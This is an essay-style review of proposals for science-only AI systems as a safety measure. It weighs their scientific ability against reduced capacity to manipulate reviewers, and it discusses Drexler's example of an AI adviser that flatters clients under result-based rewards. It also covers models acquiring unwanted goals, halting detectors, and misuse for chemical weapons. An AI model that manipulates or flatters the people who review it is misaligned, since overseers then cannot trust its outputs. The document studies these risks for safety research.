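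Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases and that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people could still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. This argument could hold even if domain restriction made an AI much worse at science.

Of these authors, Hubinger comes closest to proposing an AI confined to science, but he leaves open whether it would be competitive. None of them claims outright that such an AI would be nearly as good at science as an unrestricted one, so critics who use the contests to attack that claim are attacking a position its supposed supporters have not stated.

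### The case for general systems

Intern-S1-Pro's developers argue most directly that a large generalist can beat a specialist at the specialist's own tasks. Sutton's "bitter lesson" and Brown's remarks on OpenAI's Olympiad model also favour general systems, but they count less against domain restriction, because a developer could apply general methods to purely scientific data.

The opposing case would be strongest if a model's ability came mostly from a single general algorithm, a possibility that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark left open. Removing any large body of training text might then weaken the model in every subject.

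None of these advocates of general systems predicts that such systems will outperform specialist ones in every field without help. Weather forecasting would be hard to reconcile with that prediction. A more plausible prediction is that general models will direct specialist programs in every field, as they already direct Rosetta in protein design. Scientists would then use the specialist programs through a general model, but a science-only AI might be able to direct the same programs.

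### A broadly trained model with limited use

A developer who wants some of the safety of STEM AI could train a model on everything and restrict what people use it for. This keeps almost all of the model's scientific ability, but how much safety it keeps depends on which benefit of avoiding models of humans we consider. Leaving humans out makes an AI less able to trick people and makes reviews of its work more independent. Hubinger suggests it could also make unwanted goals easier to prevent, because a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself.

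Limiting how a model is used reduces its opportunities to trick people, though it does not remove the ability. A model that only proposes alloys has fewer chances to manipulate someone than one that gives personal advice. Hubinger describes a related safeguard for narrow agents, a detector that halts the agent in situations too unlike its training.

Drexler also suggests a way to reduce the incentive to manipulate. Suppose an AI adviser has a plan that is worth $10 million if the client adopts it. The client will adopt it half the time after an honest description and 90% of the time after a flattering one. If training rewards the adviser for results, the flattering description earns an average reward of $9 million and the honest one $5 million. If training rewards it only for how good the plan would be once adopted, both descriptions score $10 million, so the adviser gains nothing from flattery.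 Drexler warns that competition may still favour the systems that customers find most appealing.

People can recover independent review where they have a test that presentation cannot affect. Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not the prover knows what mathematicians like to read, and a load test shows whether an alloy breaks. Reviewers of a transit plan or a theory of consciousness have to rely much more on their own judgement, so the model's knowledge of how they judge remains a problem. Limits on use also do not stop a model from developing unwanted goals during its broad training. Drexler's other suggestions, such as giving the system no memory between tasks and having several different systems criticise its answers, would only make such goals harder to pursue.

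### A model for all of science

A developer could instead train a model on every natural science, mathematics and programming, but leave out fiction, news, social media and the study of people. This is close to the broadest version of Hubinger's original plan. It keeps part of all three safety benefits, because the model would have far fewer examples of persuasion and deception, less information about what its reviewers want to hear, and fewer human agents to represent. But it would still learn something about people from scientific papers and discussions of code. The filtering experiments removed text on biology or medicine rather than writing about people, so they do not show how much of the ability to manipulate would remain.

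It is also unknown how restricting an AI's domain would affect its scientific ability. Learning from several fields helped one model predict chemists' opinions of research ideas, but that model also had broad pre-training. The developer would also have to give up subjects such as psychology and economics.

Such a model could not work on aligning other AIs, but Hubinger suggests that it might help indirectly by developing technologies such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. He thinks it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would help.

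A science-wide model could produce a design, and a general model could explain it to the people who have to approve it. The design would come from a system with little information about the reviewers, which would preserve much of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The general model's explanation could still be misleading, so the reviewers would need to examine the design too.

Keeping a model ignorant of people does little to stop people from misusing it. Keep The Future Human notes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today must find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A capable and obedient AI chemist would remove that obstacle, even if it did not understand people. A science-only model might even be easier to misuse, because it would know less about why someone might want a poison. Its developers would have to control who could use it,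 as they would with a general model equally skilled in chemistry.
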